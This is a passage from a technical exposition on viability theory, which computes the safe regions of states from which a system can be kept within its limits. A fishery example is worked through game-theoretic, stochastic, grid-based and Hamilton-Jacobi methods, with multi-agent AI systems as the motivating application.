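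The order of moves can determine whether a safe region exists when the right response depends on what the others did. Suppose the group has also promised a cannery at least 45 fish a round, and the one uncontrolled agent takes anything from 7 to 17. If the other four see its catch first, they can bring the total to exactly 45 every time, and every stock from 90 to 100 is safe. If they have to commit first, they must take 38 in case it takes only 7. It may then take 17, for a total of 55, which is more than even a full lake can replace, so the safe region is empty. A designer could restore the region without changing any agent's limits by having the uncontrolled agent declare its catch first.

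*Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (2019) gives an example in continuous time. A point moves along a line at speed $(a-b)^2$, where one player chooses $a$ and the other chooses $b$, both between −1 and 1. The point can stand still or move right, but never left. A player who sees the other's choice can hold the point still forever by copying that choice, but a player who has to choose first can't stop the point from drifting right.

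In continuous time, the two conditions concern the boundary of the set. Let $p$ point outwards from the set at $x$. The set can be held by a player who sees the opponent's move if

$$\max_v \min_u\, \langle f(x,u,v),\, p\rangle \le 0,$$

and by a player who commits first if

$$\min_u \max_v\, \langle f(x,u,v),\, p\rangle \le 0.$$

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, so committing first is never easier. *Isaacs' condition* is that the two are always equal. Under this condition, Cardaliaguet (1994) proves in *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* that it makes little difference which player sees the other's moves. Even if Ursula sees Victor's, he can keep the system as close as he likes to the discriminating kernel, for as long as he likes. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents that act in rounds, because each can do a lot before anybody reacts, as the cannery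 example shows.

Knowing the opponent's future strategy is even more valuable, and a careless definition can give a player this knowledge by accident. In *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target*, Cardaliaguet (1994) constructs a game in which Victor has most of the steering power early on and Ursula has most of it later. Ursula fixes a continuous strategy at the start. For every such strategy, Victor can survive from certain starting points by using his early advantage to reach a position from which her later moves won't push him out. But the right position depends on what she will do later, and if Victor knows only her past and present moves, the discriminating kernel is empty.

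A designer would make the same mistake by tuning the controlled agents separately against each known version of the other agents and then declaring the system safe against all of them. Each version can be handled by some policy, but no single policy handles them all.

Delay also limits what the agents know, and it changes the state. Suppose that the fishing agents have to fix each catch one round ahead. The stock no longer determines what can happen next, because the coming catch $H$ is already settled. The state is now the pair $(S, H)$, and the kernel of the joint problem is

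$$35 \le H \le S - 35.$$

A stock of 80 is safe with a catch of 40 already ordered, but doomed with a catch of 50, which would leave 30 fish. A delay of $d$ rounds adds $d$ past decisions to the state. For AI agents, these past decisions might be jobs already queued or payments already sent.

A delay in reading the stock is harmless if the agents can work out the current stock from the last reading, but they can't do this when an uncontrolled agent is also fishing. If that agent takes between 7 and 10 units, last round's reading leaves the current stock uncertain by up to 6 units, and the controlled agents have to plan for the lowest possible value.

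### When the model is wrong

Write $g$ for the growth factor, which has been 2 until now. If the agents take 35 a round, the stock holds steady when $S = g(S - 35)$, or

$$S = \frac{35g}{g-1}.$$

| Growth factor | Smallest safe stock |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 64.2 |
| 2.0 | 70 |
| 1.8 | 78.75 |
| 1.6 | 93.3 |
| below about 1.54 | none |

If the designer believes that $g$ is 2 and it is really 1.8, this 10% error in the growth factor puts the true threshold 8.75 fish above the calculated one. A stock of 75 then appears safe but falls to 72, 66.6, 56.9, 39.4 and 7.9. The same error shifts the threshold more when growth is slower, and it compounds with the uncertainty about other agents. With a growth factor of 1.8 and one uncontrolled agent capped at 10, the threshold is 85.5, slightly higher than if the two adjustments were calculated separately and added.

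The simplest remedy is to treat the growth factor as a disturbance that can take any value in a range, and to compute the guaranteed kernel. In the fishery, this means using the lowest value. With more variables there may be no single worst value, and the people involved may not agree on a model.

Alvarez and colleagues study this problem for the lake described in the first section. Their stakeholders agree on the limits and on how fast the phosphorus inflow may change, but not on how the lake works. A mayor and a farmers' representative, for example, might disagree about how quickly the lake loses phosphorus and how much it recycles. Each can compute a viability kernel with their own model, but the states that lie in both kernels may not form a safe region.

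Alvarez and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their counterexample is a state in both kernels that lies on the edge of the mayor's. At the edge, the mayor's model permits only one action, which is to cut the inflow as fast as possible. According to the same model, the lake then follows the edge of the mayor's kernel until it leaves the farmers' one. The mayor can keep the lake safe by the mayor's own lights, but not inside the set that both of them accept. The failure occurs even though the two share a permissible action at every state in the overlap. (In the fishery the overlap does work, because kernels for different growth factors are nested.)

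They call a set a *consensus solution* if the lake can stay in it under every member's model and every state in it has at least one action that all the members accept. To find one, they build a single model with disturbances wide enough to reproduce each member's model, and compute its guaranteed kernel. Their main theorem is that this kernel, if it isn't empty, is a consensus solution. This is because, under the kernel's regulation map, any course that a member's model predicts is also possible in the wider model, and all of the wider model's possible courses stay in the kernel.

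They applied the method to Lake Bourget in France, with an imagined committee of four. One member accepts the published calibration, two others each allow a range for one parameter, and the fourth prefers a different formula for recycling. The committee's guaranteed kernel was non-empty with a phosphorus ceiling of 24.76 micrograms per litre and with a stricter ceiling of 15. But the kernel for the stricter ceiling became empty when they let one more parameter, the concentration at which recycling reaches half its maximum, vary between 26 and 27, around a calibrated value of 26.9. When uncertainties are added one at a time as a precaution, a small one may therefore eliminate the whole region.

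Part of this loss can come from the method. If one member believes the loss rate is 2.1 and the recycling rate is 100, and another believes they are 2.2 and 80, the wider model covers every combination in between, including many that nobody believes. It also allows the parameters to change from moment to moment. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that a larger consensus set can exist, and find one by hand for two stakeholders and two variables, but each system needs its own analysis. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any of the members' models is right, and its guarantee no longer holds if the real lake behaves in a way that none of them allowed for.

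### Agents that keep learning

The guaranteed kernel depends on bounds on the other agents' behaviour, but agents that learn can change their behaviour after the designer has measured it. Each agent's best strategy depends on the others', so agents that learn together can cycle or behave chaotically and never settle on fixed strategies.

Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, argue that safety doesn't require learning to converge, as long as it stays within bounds. Here the state $x$ is the list of all the agents' strategies, and learning changes it by the rule

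$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma F(x_t),$$

where $F$ gives the direction in which each agent adjusts and $\gamma$ is the step size. A *trapping region* is a closed and bounded set $T$ such that a learning step from any point of $T$ ends strictly inside it. Learning that starts in $T$ can therefore never leave. If $T$ is also convex, it contains at least one point at which learning would stand still, though the agents may never reach it.

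This is an invariance result, because nobody steers the learning. It is also cheap to check compared with examining all of $T$. If $T$ is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each strategy variable, and the steps are small enough, it suffices that $F$ points inwards on every face. For an $F$ that changes at a rate of at most $L$, the paper proves how small the steps must be:

$$\gamma < \frac{\text{smallest inward push on any face}}{L \times \text{largest push anywhere in the box}}.$$

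The rigorous version of the check evaluates $F$ at the centre of a face and uses $L$ to bound how much $F$ can differ elsewhere on the face. If the bound is too loose, the algorithm cuts the face in half and checks each half.

In the first example, two learners adjust one number each, $\psi$ and $\theta$, to reduce their respective losses, $\psi^4 + \epsilon\psi\theta$ and $\theta^4 - \epsilon\psi\theta$. Learning moves away from the only equilibrium, at zero, and ends up in a cycle, but a large enough square around zero still traps the pair. On the edge of a square from $-a$ to $a$, the first term of the loss pulls the learner inwards with strength $4a^3$, and the other learner can push it outwards with strength at most $\epsilon a$. The square is therefore a trapping region for small steps exactly when $\epsilon < 4a^2$.

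For $a = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.04. Czechowski and Oliehoek report that their algorithm confirmed the square for $\epsilon$ up to and including 0.04, where it required a step size below $10^{-17}$. But at 0.04 the two pushes cancel exactly at a corner, so the square doesn't meet the definition, and the tiny positive bound on the step size looks like a rounding error. A rigorous check of a safe region therefore needs arithmetic that bounds rounding errors.

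The second example is a simulated network of four traffic intersections. Each intersection learns how to divide a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic, and the designer wants every direction to get at least 20 seconds of green. The authors had no formula for $F$, so they sampled it at 125 points on each of the eight faces of the box, and it pointed inwards at every point. The check took half an hour on 32 processors, while 500 steps of actual learning took about eight hours.

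They conclude that learning will never leave the box, but their samples don't justify a claim that strong. Under their theorem, a sampled check is conclusive only if $F$ changes slowly enough between the sampled points, and they had no bound on how fast it changes here. They do describe the sampling algorithm as heuristic.

A trapping region for strategies can supply the bounds that a guaranteed kernel needs. If an analysis showed that the fishing agents' catches would stay between 7 and 8 however long they kept learning, the first section's threshold of 80 would hold without an enforced cap. The analysis requires knowing every agent's learning rule, and its result no longer holds once an owner replaces an agent. The computation required for the check also grows exponentially with the number of strategy variables, and the examples have two and four variables. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest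 that the approach might still work for agents built on large neural networks if they retrain only the last layer.

### When the guarantee can only be a probability

Some disturbances have no useful bound. A normal distribution allows errors of any size, and the worst output a language model might produce is hard to rule out. Even where bounds exist, they may be so wide that the guaranteed kernel is empty. In either case, the designer can instead require a high probability of safety over a stated number of rounds.

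Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define the *stochastic viability kernel* for a confidence level $\beta$ and a horizon $T$:

$$\mathrm{Viab}_\beta(K) = \{x_0 : \exists \pi\ \text{ such that }\ \mathbb{P}(x_t \in K \text{ for } t = 0, \ldots, T) \ge \beta\}.$$

To compute it, they work backwards. Let $W(t,x)$ be the best achievable probability of staying in $K$ from round $t$ to the end. In the last round it is 1 inside $K$ and 0 outside. In earlier rounds it is 0 outside $K$, and inside

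$$W(t,x) = \max_u\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,W(t+1,\, f(x,u,w))\,\bigr],$$

where $w$ is the random disturbance. The kernel consists of the states with $W(0,x) \ge \beta$. When $\beta$ is 1 and every one of a countable number of scenarios has a positive probability, it is the guaranteed kernel again.

Their example shows how small risks add up. A state must stay at −1, 0 or 1. Each period, the controller must move it one step up or down. Random noise then moves it another step up with probability 1%, down with probability 1%, and otherwise leaves it in place. From an edge, the controller moves the state back to the middle, where noise can't push it out that period. From the middle, the controller has to move it to an edge, where noise has a 1% chance of pushing it out.

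Under the rules Doyen and De Lara state, the probability of surviving 40 periods when starting from the middle is about 82%, not the roughly 67% they report. Their formula applies the risk in every period, as if the state stayed in the middle, but the controller alternates between the middle and an edge, so only about half of the periods are dangerous. Even at 82%, nearly one run in five fails under the best possible policy, although the risk never exceeds 1% in any period.

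Over longer runs, the numbers get worse. A constant risk of 0.1% per round gives a total risk of

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

over 1,000 rounds. To keep the total to 1%, the risk per round has to be about one in 100,000. A safety claim for agents that act thousands of times a day therefore means little unless it states the horizon.

Over an unlimited horizon, even a probabilistic safety guarantee often requires a robust region, meaning one that withstands the worst possible noise. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes that the probability of staying safe forever is zero for systems with unbounded additive noise, such as Gaussian noise. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) addresses bounded noise, assuming a given policy, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise that can come arbitrarily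 close to any value within its bounds. It proves that the system then has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state only if the safe set contains a robust region.

In the fishery, the risk depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose that one year in ten, at random, the fish grow by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. This is below the cut-off of 1.54, so the guaranteed kernel is empty, and the fishery is certain to collapse eventually. But from a full lake with everybody taking 7, it usually takes five bad years in a row to push the stock below 70, and the chance that any given five years are all bad is one in 100,000. Over 1,000 rounds the total risk is about 1%. This fishery fails the worst-case test, although many operators would accept it for a year and then review it.

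All of these calculations assume, as Doyen and De Lara's recursion does, that chance events in each round are independent of those in earlier rounds. This is doubtful for AI agents, because five agents that run on the same language model may all make the same mistake at once and may keep making it. If a designer knows only that 0.1% of rounds go wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rounds could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one deployment in a thousand fails in every round and the others never fail, to 100%, if every deployment fails exactly once. The average failure rate in the agents' logs would be the same in both cases, so the designer also has to find out how the failures cluster.

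## Computing the region in small systems

Every fishery threshold so far came from following the most restrained policy and checking whether the fishery survived, but few systems have one policy that is safest in every state. The methods below find the kernel without requiring a good policy in advance. The fishery is a useful test because the kernel they find should be 70 to 100. The fishery numbers follow from Rehm's rules and are not in the paper.

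### Deleting the doomed states

The basic algorithm works backwards from failure:

1. Start with the whole constraint set.
2. Delete every state from which no available action leads back into the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 on what remains, until a pass deletes nothing.

In symbols, $K_0 = K$ and

$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : f(x,u) \in K_n \text{ for some } u \in U(x)\}.$$

After $n$ passes, $K_n$ contains the states from which some policy can keep the system within the limits now and for $n$ more steps. Each pass checks only one step ahead, which avoids searching through whole policies.

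The algorithm stops because there are finitely many states, and the states that remain are exactly the kernel. Each remaining state has an action that keeps the system among the remaining states, so the set is controlled invariant. The algorithm never deletes a kernel state, because every kernel state has an action that keeps the system in the kernel.

With infinitely many states, the passes may go on forever, and the kernel should then be the set of states that survive all of them. *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1993) gives conditions under which it is. For the systems in the first section, it is enough that the constraint set and the set of actions are closed and bounded, and that $f$ is continuous. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves a version that also covers random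 transitions. The deterministic case holds because a state that survives every pass has, for each $n$, some actions that lead into $K_n$. These sets of actions shrink as $n$ grows, but because they are closed and bounded, at least one action belongs to all of them. That action leads to a state that also survives every pass.

Without the condition on actions, a state can survive every pass and still lie outside the kernel. Suppose an agent must choose a lease of some whole number of rounds, with no upper limit, and fails when the lease runs out. The state before the choice survives pass $n$ for every $n$, because the agent can choose a lease longer than $n$ rounds. But every lease ends, so the kernel is empty.

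In the fishery, a stock $S$ survives a pass if the agents can take 35 and still have next round's stock at or above the current threshold $a_k$. This requires $2(S-35) \ge a_k$, so the thresholds follow the rule

$$a_{k+1} = 35 + \frac{a_k}{2}, \qquad a_0 = 35.$$

They run 35, 52.5, 61.25, 65.625 and so on, by the formula

$$a_k = 70 - \frac{35}{2^k}.$$

The gap between the threshold and 70 halves with each pass but never closes. If the designer stops after five passes, the threshold is about 68.9, and the region includes a stock of 69, which collapses in the seventh round. Stopping early always makes the region too large, because each $K_n$ is a finite-horizon kernel and therefore an outer approximation.

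Stopping the algorithm early can give a region where none exists. If the fish grow by a factor of 1.53 instead of 2, no stock can feed five agents forever. Yet the algorithm still retains every stock from about 93.2 to 100 after five passes and from 99.6 to 100 after nine, and deletes the rest only on the tenth.

A designer can avoid this by starting from a set that is certainly safe and working outwards. A full lake is certainly safe, because the agents can take 35 and the lake refills. Adding the stocks from which the agents can reach a full lake in one round lowers the threshold to 85. Further passes lower it to 77.5 and then 73.75, and after $k$ passes it is $70 + 30/2^k$. Each of these sets is an inner approximation, meaning that it lies wholly inside the kernel, so the designer can stop after any pass. After five passes, the two calculations place the true threshold between 68.9 and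 70.94.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) proves a similar asymmetry for its method. When the method works by deletion, any state it classifies as doomed is doomed, whichever pass it has reached, but its classification of a state as safe is guaranteed only once further passes change nothing. When it works outwards from a target, in the version that discounts the future, any state it classifies as able to reach the target safely can do so, whichever pass it has reached.

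If fish and catches are counted in whole numbers, the deletion algorithm finishes. Its thresholds over the first six passes are 53, 62, 66, 68, 69 and 70, and the seventh pass deletes nothing.

### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

A computer can't test infinitely many states one by one, so in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994), Patrick Saint-Pierre ran the deletion algorithm on a finite grid of points spread over the constraint set. An action rarely takes the system from one grid point exactly to another, so an algorithm that required exact matches could delete almost every point. Saint-Pierre's algorithm instead draws a ball around each possible next state, wide enough to contain at least one grid point. It keeps a state if, for some action, the ball contains a grid point that hasn't been deleted. Because the grid is finite, the algorithm always stops.

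For a system that moves continuously, the algorithm first replaces the motion with time steps of length $\rho$, so that the next state is $x + \rho f(x,u)$. Saint-Pierre proved that with well-chosen steps the result converges to the true kernel, provided that the velocity changes at a limited rate from one state to the next. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre extended the proof to less regular systems and showed how the grid spacing must shrink with the time step. In Saint-Pierre's original case, the distance from any state to the nearest grid point must shrink at least as fast as $\rho^2$. The system moves a distance proportional to $\rho$ in one step, so if the distance to the nearest grid point were as large as that movement, a state drifting towards failure could appear to stand still.

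Convergence describes what happens as the grid gets finer, but a designer has to use one particular grid. Suppose the grid has a point every 4 fish and the ball reaches 2 fish either way. From a stock of 68, the agents take 35 and the remaining 33 double to 66, halfway between the grid points 64 and 68. Rounding up gives 68 again, so 68 looks permanently safe. Rounding down gives 64, then 56, 40 and 8, so 68 would be deleted. The ball contains both grid points, and Saint-Pierre's algorithm keeps a stock if at least one point in its ball survives, so it keeps 68. The computed region therefore starts at 68, although a real stock of 68 feeds everybody for only five rounds.

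*Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2018) explains how a grid can accept doomed states. With the stock of 68, each step lands near a surviving point but not on it, and the gaps add up to a path that no real system can follow. The ball around a point outside the constraint set can also contain grid points inside it. A stock of 52 leads to 34, too few fish to feed five agents, but the ball around 34 contains the grid point 36, so 52 survives the first pass. Finally, an algorithm that checks only the end of each step misses violations in between. For example, an agent's account can be in credit at two successive readings and overdrawn between them.

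#### Which way the grid errs

According to Kittel and colleagues, Saint-Pierre's algorithm approximates the region from outside, so its result generally includes some points that aren't viable, but fewer as the grid gets finer. Tabbara and colleagues warn that for systems that move in steps, the result on a finite grid may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation. They credit this observation to a 1999 chapter by Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre.

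The ball makes the computed region too large, but trying only a few actions can make it too small. Suppose the computation considers only total catches in multiples of 10. The smallest catch that feeds five agents is then 40, so the threshold comes out at 80 and the algorithm deletes 72 and 76, which are safe. Now suppose a designer has two such lakes, each with its own five agents, and uses a fine list of catches for the first and this coarse list for the second. The joint region includes a stock of 68 in the first lake, which is unsafe, and excludes a stock of 72 in the second, which is safe, so it neither contains the true kernel nor lies inside it.

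A correct result for a grid point may not hold for the states around it. A grid with a point every 5 fish gets the fishery's threshold of 70 right, since a stock of 70 leads to 70 again. But if a monitor rounds each reading to the nearest grid point, it will treat a stock of 68 as 70 and accept it, even though 68 is below the threshold.

#### Conservative versions

Bouguerra and colleagues remove the ball by choosing the grid and the actions together, so that every action leads exactly from one grid point to another. They also check the path between the points. Counting fish in whole numbers gives a grid of this kind. For a simulated robot that controls its acceleration in two dimensions, they computed kernels for seven scenarios, including some with moving obstacles and patrols to avoid. Each computation took 6 to 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop, and the robot then broke none of its constraints.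 The method requires exact equations of motion and a grid that fits them. Systems of agents built on language models are unlikely to have these.

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, by Liniger and Lygeros, keeps an ordinary grid but models its error as the action of an opponent. If one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, then states within $r$ of each other lead to states within $Lr$ of each other. Liniger and Lygeros let the opponent shift every next state by up to $Lr$, and compute the discriminating kernel from the previous section. Every state within $r$ of an accepted one then has a safe action. In the fishery, $L$ is 2 because growth doubles any difference. With $r = 2$, the threshold rises from 70 to 74, and even a stock of 72, the lowest within $r$ of 74, leads to 74.

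For a model-car track 37 cm wide, with grid points 4 cm apart, the ordinary algorithm took about 5 hours and the cautious one about 43. With points 3 cm apart, they took 12 hours and 4.6 days. The ordinary algorithm's kernel covered about 35% of the grid points at every resolution, while the cautious algorithm's kernel was smaller on coarse grids and approached 35% as the grid got finer.

In simulated driving, the cautious kernel added only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per lap, but the simulations don't show that it was safer. On the finer grid, the car was off the track in 6 of 10,000 time steps with the cautious kernel and in 3 with the ordinary one. These counts are too small to tell which kernel is safer. The guarantee also didn't apply to these runs, because Liniger and Lygeros computed the kernels from a simplified model of the car and simulated a more detailed one.

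Tabbara and colleagues divide the space into cells and work out everywhere that a whole cell could lead. They certify a cell as safe only if some action takes all of it into cells that are also safe. They certify it as doomed if even the most favourable outcomes end in failure. They then split the undecided cells and repeat. In the fishery, cells 4 fish wide give a certified safe region from 72 upwards and a certified doomed region below 64. Splitting the undecided cells in half leaves only the stocks from 68 to 70 in doubt. (This counts each cell's lower end but not its upper end.)

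Their main example is a car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. On a grid of 1,728,000 cells, they certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as doomed, which left about 17% undecided. Treating the undecided cells as unsafe gives a designer a guaranteed inner approximation of the safe region. The "doomed" label applies only to a car limited to the three steering commands they tested, since a car with more choices might escape.

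### The safety value function

The methods so far sort states into safe and doomed. A *safety value function* also grades them. Let the margin $\ell(x)$ be a number that is non-negative inside the constraint set and negative outside it. The value of a state is the smallest margin along the best available trajectory:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

If $V(x)$ is zero or more, some policy never breaks a limit, and if it is negative, every policy eventually does. The viability kernel is therefore the set where $V \ge 0$. (This assumes that a best trajectory exists, which the conditions on $f$ and the actions ensure if the margin is continuous.)

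To compute $V$, split the trajectory into the present and the rest. The smallest margin overall is either today's margin or the smallest later one, whichever is lower. The agents can't change today's margin, so the best they can do is choose the action whose next state has the highest value:

$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u} V\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) states this equation as a theorem. For the guaranteed kernel, the second term becomes $\max_u \min_v V(f(x,u,v))$, with $v$ as in the previous section.

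The usual way to solve the equation is to start with $V_0 = \ell$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. This is the deletion algorithm again, with numbers instead of verdicts, since $V_k \ge 0$ exactly on $K_k$. In the fishery, let the margin be $S - 35$. After one pass the value is the smaller of $S - 35$ and $2(S-35) - 35$, which is non-negative from 52.5 upwards, as before. In the limit,

$$V(S) = \begin{cases} S - 35 & \text{if } S \ge 70,\\ -35 & \text{if } S < 70,\end{cases}$$

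assuming that agents who can't take 35 take whatever is left.

The value drops from 35 to −35 at the edge of the kernel. A stock of 70 has a value of 35, but catching one extra fish makes the group's failure unavoidable. The value measures how close the system comes to failure under the best play, so it can be high in a state that leaves no room for mistakes. An overseer can find the room for error in the regulation map.

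The equation also has wrong solutions. In the fishery, a function that equals −35 everywhere satisfies it, although this would mean that no stock is safe. Starting from $\ell$ and working down avoids the problem. Reinforcement learning often avoids it by discounting, which multiplies each later margin by a further factor below one and gives the equation a single solution. But Tabbara and colleagues point out that discounting gives every safe state a value of zero, because the discounted margins shrink toward zero over time. A test for a positive value then can't certify any safe state, so they leave out the discount when the task is only to avoid failure.

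#### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

For a system that moves continuously, the same argument leads to a differential equation. Let $V(x,t)$ be the best achievable smallest margin over the next $t$ units of time. In a short time $\delta$ the state moves by about $\delta f(x,u)$ and the remaining time falls by $\delta$, so

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V\bigl(x + \delta f(x,u),\, t - \delta\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

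Where $V$ is smooth, the second term is approximately

$$V(x,t) + \delta\Bigl(\max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u) - \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}\Bigr).$$

Subtracting $V(x,t)$ from both sides and letting $\delta$ shrink gives

$$\min\Bigl\{\ell(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u) - \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}\Bigr\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x).$$

This is the equation behind *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents this method as one of the two most widely used ways to certify that a control system is safe. At every state, either the worst moment is now and the value equals the margin, or the worst moment lies ahead and the best control holds the value constant. $V$ has no gradient at its corners, so mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution there, called a viscosity solution.

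For many systems, $V(x,t)$ converges as the horizon grows, and the time derivative vanishes. The viability kernel is the set where the limiting value is at least zero. On its boundary, the equation requires $\max_u \nabla V \cdot f \ge 0$, so some control keeps the system from crossing outwards. This is Nagumo's condition from the first section, with a choice of control added.

A braking car gives a solution that can be checked by hand. Let $d$ be the distance to a wall, $s$ the speed towards it and $b$ the strongest braking, and let the margin be $d$. While the car is moving towards the wall, its value is the distance left after braking as hard as possible:

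$$V = d - \frac{s^2}{2b}.$$

Under full braking, distance changes at rate $-s$ and speed at rate $-b$, so $V$ changes at rate $-s + (s/b)\,b = 0$, as the equation requires. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared has a value of zero 10 metres from the wall, so at that point it is on the edge of the kernel and must brake fully at once.

Few systems have a formula like this, so programs usually solve the equation on a grid. Their results become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. Tabbara and colleagues note that on a finite grid the standard solvers guarantee neither an overestimate nor an underestimate. Grids also become too large to compute as the number of variables grows. Tabbara and colleagues' method ran out of memory after classifying 11.5% of the space for a five-variable model of a bicycle, in a task that also involved reaching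 a target.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs to know whether a computed region can include states outside the viability kernel, omit states inside it, or both. This depends on the rounding, the list of actions and what the program checks between steps, so it isn't enough to say that the region was computed with Saint-Pierre's algorithm. The designer should state whether the region is an inner approximation and, if so, which step in the method makes it one. The designer should also say whether the guarantee covers every state that the monitor will treat as safe or only the grid points.

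Convergence needs two checks. The first is whether the passes stopped because nothing changed, rather than because the program reached a time limit or a tolerance. The second is whether the region stays the same on a finer grid. Agreement between two grids is encouraging but doesn't show the direction of the remaining error, and the answer may not improve steadily as the grid gets finer. For example, with points every 8, 4 and 2 fish and a ball whose radius is half the spacing, Saint-Pierre's algorithm puts the fishery's threshold at 72, 68 and 70 respectively. Computing both an inner and an outer approximation is more informative, because the true region lies between them.

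The reviewer should also test the region by simulation, especially near its boundary. Tabbara and colleagues simulated one random state from each certified safe cell for 1,000 steps. For each certified doomed cell, they tried every sequence of actions from a random state and from all eight corners. Every run agreed with the certificate. Such a test must run long enough for small errors to show. A stock that is $e$ fish below the fishery's threshold survives for roughly $\log_2(35/e)$ rounds, so a test has to run for about 13 rounds to expose an error of a hundredth of a fish.

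The simulation should use separate code and the most detailed model available, and it shouldn't reuse the grid. A simulator that also rounded 66 up to 68 would show a stock of 68 surviving forever.

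## Approximating the region when there are many variables

With savings included, Rehm's fishery has six state variables: the stock and five accounts. A grid with 100 points for each has $100^6 = 10^{12}$ cells. Every new agent multiplies the number by 100, so ten agents need $10^{22}$ cells. Actions add to the work. If each agent chooses among ten possible catches, five agents have $10^5$ joint actions, and one pass of the deletion algorithm may need $10^{17}$ checks. At a billion checks a second, that takes about three years. (As before, the fishery figures follow from Rehm's rules and are not in the paper.)

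Control engineers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the limit for ordinary grid solvers at about five variables, and note that attempts at seven, on very coarse grids, quickly accumulated numerical errors. Methods for getting past this limit either exploit special structure in the system or accept errors. Excluding some safe states reduces performance, but the region no longer guarantees safety if it includes states from which failure is unavoidable.

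Sometimes the designer can remove variables by changing the rules. If a law lets the fishing agents pool their savings, only two variables remain, the fish stock and the total saved. A grid with 100 points for each variable has 10,000 cells.

### Splitting the system into parts

Two grids with three variables each have two million cells in total, while one grid with six variables has $10^{12}$. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* proves when a linear system can be split like this without error. The two parts must not influence each other, and each must have its own constraints and its own controls, with no limit linking the two sets of controls. The viability kernel then consists of every combination of a state from the first part's kernel and a state from the second's.

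A shared control breaks the result. The paper's counterexample has two variables that must both stay between −1 and 1, and one control $u$ with the same limits:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 - u.$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first variable needs $u = -1$ to stay in bounds and the second needs $u = 1$, so no single control can keep both in bounds. Over an unlimited horizon, splitting the system gives the whole square as the safe region, but the true kernel is only the diagonal line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, which has zero area. From any starting point off that line, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ grows exponentially whatever the control does.

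The same applies to agents that draw on one resource. If we split the fishery into five, with one agent each, a stock of 14 appears to be enough for each agent, although together they need 70. If each agent instead treats the other four as opponents with a cap of 10 fish, the threshold is the 94 found earlier, which is safe but excludes most of the kernel.

Bansal and Tomlin show the same failure with three vehicles, two trying to avoid a collision and a third, the pursuer, trying to cause one. Engineers usually work out the unsafe states for each pair and combine them, but a vehicle escaping the pursuer may run into its partner. The pairwise method therefore misses some unsafe states, including one from which the pursuer can force the other two to collide.

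### Regions described by formulas

For linear systems, a computer can store a region as a simple shape instead of a list of cells. An ellipsoid in $n$ variables takes $n(n+3)/2$ numbers, which is 27 for six variables and 5,150 for a hundred. *A Modified Riccati Transformation* describes two algorithms that compute such shapes for linear systems with convex constraints, and the computation they need grows only polynomially with the number of variables. A shape that lies inside the kernel may leave out some safe states, but it includes no unsafe ones. When the system isn't linear, these methods often replace it with a linear approximation, and Bansal and Tomlin warn that the resulting region can be far too conservative.

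The fishery turns out to be easy by this route. Its only nonlinear feature is the cap at 100 fish, and since extra fish never hurt the agents, we can replace the growth rule with two linear inequalities:

$$S_{t+1} \le 2(S_t - H_t), \qquad S_{t+1} \le 100.$$

The other rules are already linear. To test whether a stock and set of accounts can last twelve rounds, a standard linear-programming solver looks for 60 catches and 12 later stocks that satisfy all the inequalities. With a hundred agents, there are 1,200 catches to find, which is still a small problem. If we also require the final stock to be at least 70, every state that passes can be kept safe forever, so the test gives an inner approximation. The test assumes all the agents cooperate, and it checks one state at a time.

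Polynomials can describe curved regions. The solver searches for a polynomial that is negative everywhere outside the constraint set. Wherever the polynomial equals zero, some control must be able to keep it from decreasing. The states where it is non-negative then form a controlled invariant set. The braking car's value from the previous section, $d - s^2/2b$, is one such polynomial. To prove that these conditions hold, the solver rewrites the relevant expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative.

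This method works when the dynamics and constraints are polynomial. It can handle more variables than a grid can, but still only a limited number, because a polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients in six variables and 316,251 in fifty. Any certificate it finds is conservative, apart from rounding error, but it may fail to find one even for a simple system.

### Replacing many agents by their distribution

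When the agents are identical, we only need to record how many are at each level of savings, not which ones. This cuts the fishery's $10^{12}$ cells to about nine billion. With a very large population, we can go further and record only the fraction of agents at each level.

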